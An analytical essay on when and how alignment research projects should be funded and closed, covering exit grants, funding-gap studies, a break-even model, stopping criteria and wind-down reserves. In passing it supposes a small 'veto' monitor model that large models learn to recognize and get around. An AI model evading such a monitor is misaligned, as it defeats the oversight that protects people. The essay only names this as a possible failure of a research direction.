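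When it described the grant, Open Philanthropy did not say why it was leaving the Center for AI Safety. It may have doubted the work or wanted other donors to take over. Either way, one of the field's largest funders spent nearly $1.9 million to end its support, when it could presumably have spent nothing more and let its earlier support run out. Such spending can be sensible, because a charity that suddenly loses a large donor may have to break contracts with its staff, and other groups will be slower to rely on a funder that lets this happen.

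The exit grant did not end the center, which was still active in November 2026. Both recipients were organizations with their own names and boards, so the two grants also show a flaw in the usual comparison. Most alignment organizations depend on grants, which lapse in the same way as a university lab's, but the two kinds of group differ in how much they have left when the money stops.

Sometimes a funding program ends and the groups it paid for carry on as before. When Open Philanthropy closed its program for university groups, it handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organization, so most of the student groups changed donors. Open Philanthropy had wanted for some time to move its small grant programs elsewhere, and it thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record of supporting such groups.

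### What a funding gap does to staff

Tham and colleagues measured what happens to people when research funding is interrupted. They studied labs whose R01, the NIH's main grant for a research project, was up for renewal. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but about 20% of the renewals left a funding gap of more than 30 days. They linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data, then compared how people's careers changed in labs with a gap and in labs whose money arrived on time, which removes trends that affected both groups equally.

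In labs with only one R01, a gap raised the chance that a person was no longer working in the US by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a gap appear to have left the country for good. For trainees, such as PhD students and recent graduates in temporary research posts, the increase was 6.1 points, about twice the average. Gaps also reduced earnings by about 20%.

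In labs with several grants, Tham and colleagues found no effect, probably because the head of the lab can pay people from another project until the money returns. This fits the argument for grants. A lab with a single grant, even one that has existed for 20 years, is exposed in much the same way as a nonprofit with a single donor. A funder who wants a grant to end easily should therefore look for an existing group that also has other sources of money.

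The harm in the study fell on research that the NIH still thought was worth funding. If a direction has failed, some of the staff ought to move to other work, so their departure is partly a benefit. A permanent lapse in funding would probably also push out more people than a gap of a month or two. An alignment researcher who moved to an American AI company would not appear as a loss in data on who works in the US, but the move might still be a loss to independent research.

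Some universities cover such gaps with bridge funding, short-term money that keeps a lab going between grants. This protects staff when a funder is slow, but it also means the university can continue a research direction after the funder has stopped supporting it, at least for a few months.

### Does the direction end with the money?

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, a much more drastic loss than that of a grant. They used an algorithm that compares the words and subject labels of articles to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked. The average subfield contained about 76 articles by the year of the death. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientists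 were still alive.

After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while people who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. Since the co-authors had produced only about 11% of the articles, the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Within five years, the outsiders' extra articles had fully offset the co-authors' decline. Grants followed the same pattern as articles.

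The outsiders' work was also unusually influential. They published about 38% more articles that were among the most-cited 1%, but no more rarely cited ones. Most had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but relied on more recent ideas and on literature from outside the subfield.

The stars had not used formal power to keep these people out. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a dominant figure. The increase was larger in subfields whose star had been especially accomplished, which fits that explanation.

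So a direction can survive the loss of its leading researcher, and may even improve. If everyone associates vetoes with Plumbline, researchers with a better method may not apply for grants to work on them until Plumbline is gone. But if a funder lets Plumbline's grant lapse because the whole direction looks hopeless, other people may take it up with other donors' money.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Biomedical research teams are rarely as small as those in pure mathematics, which includes some alignment theory. Biomedicine also has far more potential newcomers than alignment does. US medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while McAleese counted roughly 600 full-time staff at technical AI safety groups. If only five people work on an alignment direction and one grant pays all of them, the direction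 may well end when the grant does.

### How hard it is to change subject

The original researchers may also keep working on the same direction after a grant lapses, because changing subject is hard. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied competitions in which the NIH set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. A typical competition offered $2 million to $3 million. Myers looked at which scientists applied, how much money they could expect, and how far the topic was from their earlier work. If scientists pass up a well-funded competition because its topic is slightly unfamiliar, the money they forgo gives a dollar measure of how hard it is for them to switch.

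He found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The standard deviation here measures how much new projects typically vary in their distance from a scientist's past work. An early version of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small move, and projects that far apart look like the same job to an outsider. Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away, which is about average for a next project, would be testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys.

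Scientists want more money to make larger changes to their research. Myers (2019), *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that they would want to expect roughly $4 million before changing their work by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. Familiarity with a topic was also a much better predictor than money of who would apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

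Changing research direction is expensive partly because a single machine in a biomedical lab often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have specialized knowledge that is less useful in a new area, and preferences about what they study. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reports on a study of papers and patents, led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones, which found that work has less impact the further researchers have moved from their previous topic. Yet in 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a lab change its focus.

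Myers's statements differ on whether a change in research direction lasts after a funder has paid for it. In 2019 he wrote that the effects of winning one of these grants faded after four to five years. In his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), he answered "yes" to whether redirections persist. If the effects fade, some researchers who were paid to leave a failed direction may return to it.

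Alignment researchers can probably change subject more easily than virologists. Someone who runs experiments on language models can use the same computers, and much of the same code, to study a different question. Leech described a quick turnover of research agendas, which is consistent with this. Theorists have less they can reuse, and people who joined a group because they believed in its idea may not want to leave it. When a grant lapses, many researchers will first look for another donor who likes the old direction, or for a nearby topic that lets them keep most of it.

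### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show how much an easier ending is worth. A funder has to choose between founding an organization for a direction and giving a grant for the same work to an existing group. The planned research costs the same in both cases, so the model ignores that cost. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the direction succeeds.
- V is the value of success to the funder, net of later costs, if an existing group does the work.
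- m is the organization's multiplier on V. If m is 1.2, success is worth 20% more because a dedicated organization achieved it.
- S is the cost of starting the organization.
- L is the expected loss if the direction fails, written L_org for the organization and L_grant for the grant.

The loss after a failure has two parts. One is the cost of ending the work, such as legal fees and final salaries. The other is the money that the group spends if it carries on anyway:

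L = ending cost + (chance of carrying on) × (years) × (yearly cost) × (1 − r)

Here r is the worth of the later work relative to the funder's next best use of the money. The funder loses every dollar spent on the later work if r is 0, and loses nothing if r is 1, because the work is then as good as whatever else the funder would have supported.

Founding the organization has an expected value of pmV − S − (1 − p)L_org, and the grant has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L_grant. Founding is therefore better if

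p(m − 1)V > S + (1 − p)(L_org − L_grant)

The left side is the funder's expected gain from having a dedicated organization, and the right side is the extra cost of starting and ending one. The figures below are invented, with amounts in millions of dollars. They assume a 30% chance of a success worth $10 million, and later work worth a quarter of the next best use (r = 0.25).

| | New organization | Grant to an existing group |
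|---|---|---|
| Start-up cost | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ending cost | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of carrying on after failure | 60% | 30% |
| Extra years if it carries on | 2 | 1 |
| Yearly cost | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss after failure (L) | 1.1 | 0.275 |

If the research direction fails, the expected loss in millions of dollars is 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 1.1 for the organization and 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.275 for the grant. The difference is $825,000. The chance of failure is 70%, so the grant's easier ending is worth about $580,000 to the funder at the start. Adding the start-up cost brings the organization's total disadvantage to about $880,000. Since pV is $3 million, success has to be worth about 29% more with an organization to make up for this.

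If an organization instead raises the chance of success but not the value of success, that chance has to rise from 30% to about 38%. This is a proportional increase of slightly less than 29%, because a higher chance of success also makes the costs of failure less likely.

The 29% has three sources. The start-up cost accounts for 10 percentage points, the greater risk that an organization carries on after a failure for nearly 16, and the difference in ending costs for only 3.5. In this example, not having to close anything is the smallest advantage, though it is the one people usually mention. Doubling the cost of closure to $400,000 would raise the hurdle by less than 5 points.

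### Is the later work any good?

Most of the advantage of a grant therefore depends on r. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| Worth of later work (r) | L_org | L_grant | How much better the organization must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 34.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.275 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 13.5% |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 3% |

If the later work is as good as the funder's next best use of the money, the hurdle falls to 13.5%, most of which is the start-up cost. If the later work is better, the losses become gains, and the organization's tendency to carry on is an advantage because the team moves on to something more useful than anything else the funder could have supported.

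This probably happened when the Future of Humanity Institute turned from human enhancement to catastrophic risks and AI. A donor who cared about existential risk would have given the later work a very high r. For Ought, r depends on the donor. A donor who wanted better reasoning tools could give Elicit a high r, while one who wanted to know whether factored cognition can align AI systems would give it a low r. Donors to MIRI could disagree in the same way about its campaign for a halt.

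The evidence on changing subject suggests a fairly low r for a typical group. If researchers stay close to what they know, as the scientists in Myers's data did, their next project may share the weakness that made the last one fail. If Plumbline's veto fails because large models can recognize and get around any small model, a better-trained one is likely to fail too. If the staff move to a distant subject, they face the penalty that Wang and Jones found. The best prospects are probably problems that need the same skills but don't depend on the same bet, such as testing other people's vetoes.

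However, Myers found that targeted grants may attract scientists who are productive enough to more than offset the extra cost of getting them to change direction. A good team whose idea failed can still be a better investment than a weak team with a new idea.

The value of r also depends on how much money is in the field. When donations are scarce, a failed group that carries on takes money from something good. If donations become plentiful, the next best use of that money may be a weak project or no project at all. The same later work then has a higher r, and it matters less that organizations are hard to end.

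### When an easy ending matters little, or does harm

The result also depends heavily on V, the value of success. If V is $100 million instead of $10 million, the organization has to be only about 3% better. Many funders of alignment research think success could help prevent a catastrophe, and would put V far higher. For them, ending costs matter much less than which arrangement is more likely to work. An easy ending matters most for modest projects whose value is close to their cost.

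A lower chance of success raises the hurdle only if V, the value of success, stays the same. With a 10% chance of success and V at $10 million, the organization would have to be about twice as good as the existing group, although the research would hardly be worth funding in either form. If V is $100 million instead, the hurdle is again about 10%.

The grant's advantage also shrinks if the existing group has as much to lose from an ending as a new organization would. A lab that depends on a single grant may be in that position, and may resist an ending just as hard. If its expected loss after a failure were the same as a new organization's, the two would differ only in start-up cost, and the new organization would need to be only 10% better.

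The basic model also assumes that a grant lapses only after a direction has failed. In practice, a grant can also lapse while a direction is still promising, because the funder is slow, short of cash or mistaken. The funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied all interrupted work that the NIH later renewed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lapse at the existing group ends a direction that would have succeeded, while the new organization has enough reserves to survive one. The funder then loses a tenth of the $3 million it expected from success, and the hurdle falls from 29% to about 19%.

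There is very little evidence on m, because nobody can run the same research direction in both a new organization and an existing group and compare the results. The Future of Humanity Institute's trouble with hiring at Oxford suggests that m can be large when the host is a bad one. A new organization that was free to hire might have beaten that arrangement by far more than 29%. Coordinal is an example in the other direction, because an established lab could have spared its founder much of the work of running a company.

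## Which arrangements help an organization stop in time?

If the founders in the break-even example could cut the risk that their organization carries on after a failure from 60% to 30%, it would need to be only about 19% better than an existing group, instead of 29%. Founders and donors can try to reduce this risk in several ways, all easier to agree on before anyone's job is at stake. The alignment cases show little about how well these arrangements work, so most of the evidence comes from charities, government research programs and banks.

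### Stopping criteria

A stopping criterion is a result, chosen in advance, that will lead a group to end a project. A good one includes a measurement, a threshold, a date and the name of whoever decides. Plumbline's founders could have agreed at the start that the board would close the veto program if the small model caught fewer than 90% of planted harmful actions after three years. When the model caught 70%, the staff could still have asked for another attempt, but they would have had to explain why they no longer accepted their own standard.

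*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news about a losing project. Setting minimum targets, with a change of policy if the project missed them, was among the three most effective. This is only modest support for such targets, since Staw's original finding on escalation has proved hard to replicate.

### How No Lean Season ended

Evidence Action, a charity that runs health and anti-poverty programs, publicly tested its No Lean Season program and then closed it. The program offered poor rural households in northern Bangladesh a small interest-free loan before the hungry season that precedes the harvest. The loan covered bus fare and a few nights' lodging so that one member could look for work elsewhere.

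About 35% of these households sent someone away to work even without a loan, according to Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*. In trials in 2008 and 2014, a loan offer raised that share by 22 to 25 percentage points, and by 40 points in villages where most eligible households got an offer. In 2017 the program expanded to about 158,000 households. The researchers randomly chose 40 of a local lender's 110 branches to make loans, and the lender offered loans to every eligible household in selected villages around those branches. They compared these villages with villages near branches that made no loans. This time the offers raised migration by only 4 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

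GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, halved its estimate of No Lean Season's cost-effectiveness and removed the program from its list of top charities. The program still had more than two years of funding, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* (2018). Evidence Action stopped raising money for it anyway, changed the design and began a second large trial. It announced that it would not seek new funding unless it could find and fix the source of the problem, according to NPR's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money* (2019).

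Evidence Action never got to apply that condition. In February 2019 it heard allegations of bribery involving the local organization that ran the program, and it ended the contract. Outside investigators could not corroborate any bribe. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* estimated that it might take one to two years to find a new partner and regain lost ground. Evidence Action closed the program in mid-2019, before the second trial's results were available. The earlier trial's disappointing results made the program easier to give up, but Evidence Action would probably have kept it going for at least another year if it hadn't lost its partner.

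Waiting for the second trial might not have settled the matter. It found an increase of 12 points in the districts where the early trials took place and none in the new districts. Evidence Action's condition, as NPR reported it, included no minimum effect, so its managers could have concluded either that the program was partly fixed or that it had failed again.

Even a charity that tests its work carefully seems to rarely end a program only because an evaluation showed no clear benefit. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* describes four programs the charity has dropped, and just one of them, an HIV education program in Botswana, ended for that reason alone.

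### When a criterion measures the wrong thing

In 2017, the lender's staff had targets for how many loans they made. The safest way to meet them was to lend to people who already planned to travel, although the loan did little for them. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that even after the lender dropped the explicit targets in 2018, loan officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching these people as into reaching those who would travel only with a loan. In both 2008 and 2018, about 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated, so anyone judging the program by the lender's records would have concluded that it worked as well as ever.

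An alignment group could make the same mistake by counting how many harmful actions its tool blocks, if a simpler tool would also block most of them. DeepMind's team avoided this by comparing sparse autoencoders with a linear probe.

A strict criterion can also measure the wrong thing. The founders of the Maternal Health Initiative trained nurses and midwives in Ghana to advise new mothers on contraception, and aimed to raise contraceptive use by 10%. *Why We Shut Down*, by Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson, reports that the pilot achieved about 3%. The founders could have justified another attempt, because the best-run clinic had reached 10%, but missing the target led them to reread the earlier research and question the target itself. They noticed that similar programs in Burkina Faso and Tanzania had not changed pregnancy rates, probably because breastfeeding and abstinence already protected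 many new mothers. The charity could therefore have met its target in every clinic and prevented hardly any pregnancies.

Exploratory research is harder to judge by fixed criteria, because researchers learn what to measure as they go. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, agrees on milestones with each team and rates its progress every quarter as green, yellow or red. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, the agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, and at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The agency has no rule that closes a project automatically. A project rated red had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row.

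This discretion protects good projects through a few bad months, but it also makes it easy to lower the standard for weak ones. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that the agency changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance, so the staff do seem to act on bad news. It is much harder to find out whether the projects they cut short would have recovered. A small nonprofit without an outside manager could allow itself similar discretion if, each time it changed a criterion, it published the old one, the new one and the reason for the change.

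### Fixed terms

A fixed term makes closure the default, because the organization ends on a known date unless somebody acts to extend it. Focused research organizations work this way, each building a particular tool or dataset that is too large a job for a university lab. Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* gives a typical term of three to seven years and initial funding of $20 million to $50 million, with milestones set in advance. An early proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists recommended fixed terms to prevent "mission creep and organizational aging", and licensing or releasing the intellectual property when the organization ends. The idea dates from 2020, so an organization with a seven-year term would not yet have reached its closing date.

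A funder can end its support on schedule without closing the organization. The US National Science Foundation funds its university-based Engineering Research Centers for ten or eleven years and then expects them to support themselves, according to *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*. The ERC Association's *Life After NSF* cites a 2010 survey in which more than 80% of 31 such centers had continued successfully, mostly with less money and fewer staff. The foundation wanted the centers to last, but a donor who hopes a time limit will close a failing alignment group should expect the group to spend the last years of its grant looking for other donors.

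Looking for new funding also changes an organization's work. The ERC Association warns that basic research is among the activities most at risk when the foundation's money stops. An alignment group in the same position might survive by selling safety tests to companies while dropping the theoretical research its first donor had funded.

Whole organizations sometimes close on a schedule they set at the start. WaterSHED planned to spend ten years building a market for water and sanitation products in Cambodia and then leave, and it closed in 2021, according to Devex's *Is there a good way for an NGO to go out of business?*. A fixed term suited this work well because local businesses could keep selling the products.

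UIDP, a network of universities and companies, notes that a time limit of, say, five years complicates scientists' careers and is too short for some projects. People with families or permanent jobs may not apply, and those who join will start looking for their next job well before the end, when the group needs them to finish and write up the work.

### Fiscal sponsorship and the Long-Term Future Fund

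In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity houses a project, receives its donations, pays its staff and keeps its accounts. The project never becomes a separate legal entity, so nobody has to dissolve one when the project ends, and the charity already holds any leftover money. If Plumbline were sponsored, it could not become an inactive organization that still had a board and a bank account.

The sponsor is legally responsible for the project, though, and may restrict what it does. Manifold Markets' *Legal notes* warn that a US charity can endanger its tax exemption by giving money to individuals without records showing that its reasons for choosing them fit its charitable purpose. A cautious sponsor may therefore be slow to approve anything unusual. Sponsors also usually charge a percentage of donations, so they have a mild incentive to keep a project open.

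The Long-Term Future Fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism in much this way. When its managers decided to step back in 2026, they had to decide what to do with its name and about $3.7 million, but they had no legal entity to close. They thought donors had trusted them personally, so they kept control of up to three-quarters of the money. They planned to grant most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. The rest went to the new Transformative AI Fund, which could then make grants before it had raised any money itself. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had started Lightcone Commons, so the platform waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

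Retiring the name meant losing its recognition among people with early ideas, who had known for years that they could apply to the fund at any time without an introduction. The new fund also takes open applications, but it will have to become equally well known. The benefit is that donors will judge its team on its own decisions. The polio foundation, by contrast, used its famous name and its volunteers for a new cause.

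It isn't clear that sponsorship made the fund easier to close. The managers' wish to do other work probably mattered more than the fund's legal form. None of the alignment cases shows whether sponsored projects stop sooner than independent ones.

### Independent boards and the Lightcone offices

People who did not start a project should find it easier to end. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted how much a bank wrote off in bad loans. Write-offs did not predict turnover, so the executives were probably not leaving because of the losses. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied a working organization and found conditional support for having someone else make the later decisions about a project.

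A new bank executive works full time, can read every loan file and may be glad to blame a predecessor, but an unpaid director of a research nonprofit mostly sees what the staff choose to present and may have joined because the founder is a friend. Financial independence also doesn't guarantee that a board will judge the research, as Ought's board showed.

In the comments on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, a consultant to nonprofits argued that the board should decide whether to close an organization. The consultant had recommended closing an organization or ending a program perhaps a dozen times, and remembered only one organization that took the advice seriously. Another commenter preferred to trust the people running the project, because closing it usually goes against their own interests. That is a good reason to believe founders, but only when they say they should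 stop.

Lightcone's founders closed a popular project that an outside board might well have kept. Lightcone, which builds infrastructure for people working on risks from AI, opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* estimates that 500 to 600 people used the offices, and three organizations had their main office there, so any criterion based on attendance would have favored staying open.

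Habryka, who led Lightcone, decided to close the offices because he had come to doubt the community they served. He thought the offices were worth running only if that community was roughly on track to solve important problems. He believed it had helped create the leading AI companies and speed up a race between them, and the collapse of FTX had further reduced his trust. A colleague added practical reasons, such as the cost of running two sites. Habryka was open about his uncertainty, and nobody had measured whether the offices did harm. But he had identified the assumption the project depended on and acted when he stopped believing it, a decision that visitor numbers would not have prompted.

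The staff gave about two months' notice in January 2023 and interviewed the leaders of the three organizations and 13 other users about the effects. They could leave quickly because they had avoided a long lease. They paid about one and a half times the rent they needed to, partly because they had wanted to open fast and partly because they wanted to be able to move out within two months. The extra rent came to roughly $23,000 a month, much of it for the option to leave quickly.

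Lightcone later ran Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and usually charges for them. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas more than 100 people had regular access to the old offices. A reader asked whether Lighthaven was just a more lavish version of the project Lightcone had closed. The reply was that charging people had made the incentives healthier, and that Lightcone now chose more carefully whom it supported.

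### Money for winding down

A group that waits until its last month of money has few good ways to close. If Plumbline costs $1.5 million a year, a reserve of $375,000 would pay for three months in which the staff could write up their results, look for jobs and file the legal papers. But they may spend the reserve on one more attempt. A donor can prevent this by holding the money and agreeing in advance to pay it as an exit grant only when the group closes.

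Evidence Action had enough money left to finish the second trial and close No Lean Season properly. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* explains that GiveWell donors' share of the remaining money would go to a deworming program by default. GiveWell planned to recommend a correspondingly smaller grant to that program later in the year, so that the program would not gain from the closure. However, the former local partner still held some of No Lean Season's money and had not agreed to return it, which shows why a reserve is safer in an account that the charity controls.

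Some donors have begun to pay for charities to wind down. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* describes a funder that had set money aside for this for the first time. Such money might also help people stop earlier. Making bad outcomes less threatening was another of the three most effective methods in Simonson and Staw's comparison, and a few months' pay makes a closure less threatening. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that charities with reserves close sooner.

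A group that closes with money left can also save parts of its work. Alvea, the vaccine company, returned its remaining money to investors and helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit that does early research on vaccines and other medical defenses. When Alvea announced the closure, it was still working to transfer some of its vaccine technology to partner companies. An alignment group will usually have less to sell, but it can release its code and data and explain what went wrong. Plumbline's most useful output might be a description of how large models got past the veto, which nobody else could write as easily.

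### The cost of stopping too soon

The anonymous post on project cancellations raised the concern that the effective altruism community, which funds much alignment work, had become too willing to quit. Long shots usually look like failures at first, and if people praise founders for closing, some will give up on work that needed more time.

AIM, the incubator that launched the Maternal Health Initiative, took the opposite view in a reply. It argued that closing the weakest two of six new charities after two years, and moving their staff and money to the best two, would do far more good. That would close about 33% of charities, roughly double AIM's actual rate. AIM also estimated that about 75% of founders who close a charity go on to other very valuable work. The post's author answered that those jobs attract excellent applicants anyway, so moving the founders may achieve less than moving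 the money.

Another commenter had talked to about ten founders, and roughly 70% of them had felt hopeless at least once. The commenter's own charity had nearly given up four or five times and was now treating four to five times as many people as a year earlier. Stories like this are a biased sample, because founders who persisted and still failed are less likely to tell them, but they do show that feeling hopeless is a poor criterion for deciding when to stop.

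The break-even example, which assumed a 30% chance of a success worth $10 million, gives a rough idea of how strict a criterion should be. A criterion that stopped every failed direction at once would save the funder an average of $630,000 in later work. If it also stopped one in five of the directions that would have succeeded, it would cost an average of $600,000, erasing nearly all the savings. If success were worth $100 million, those mistakes would cost $6 million. A funder who thinks an alignment direction could help prevent a catastrophe should therefore be reluctant to close it automatically over a missed target, and could have a miss trigger an outside review instead.
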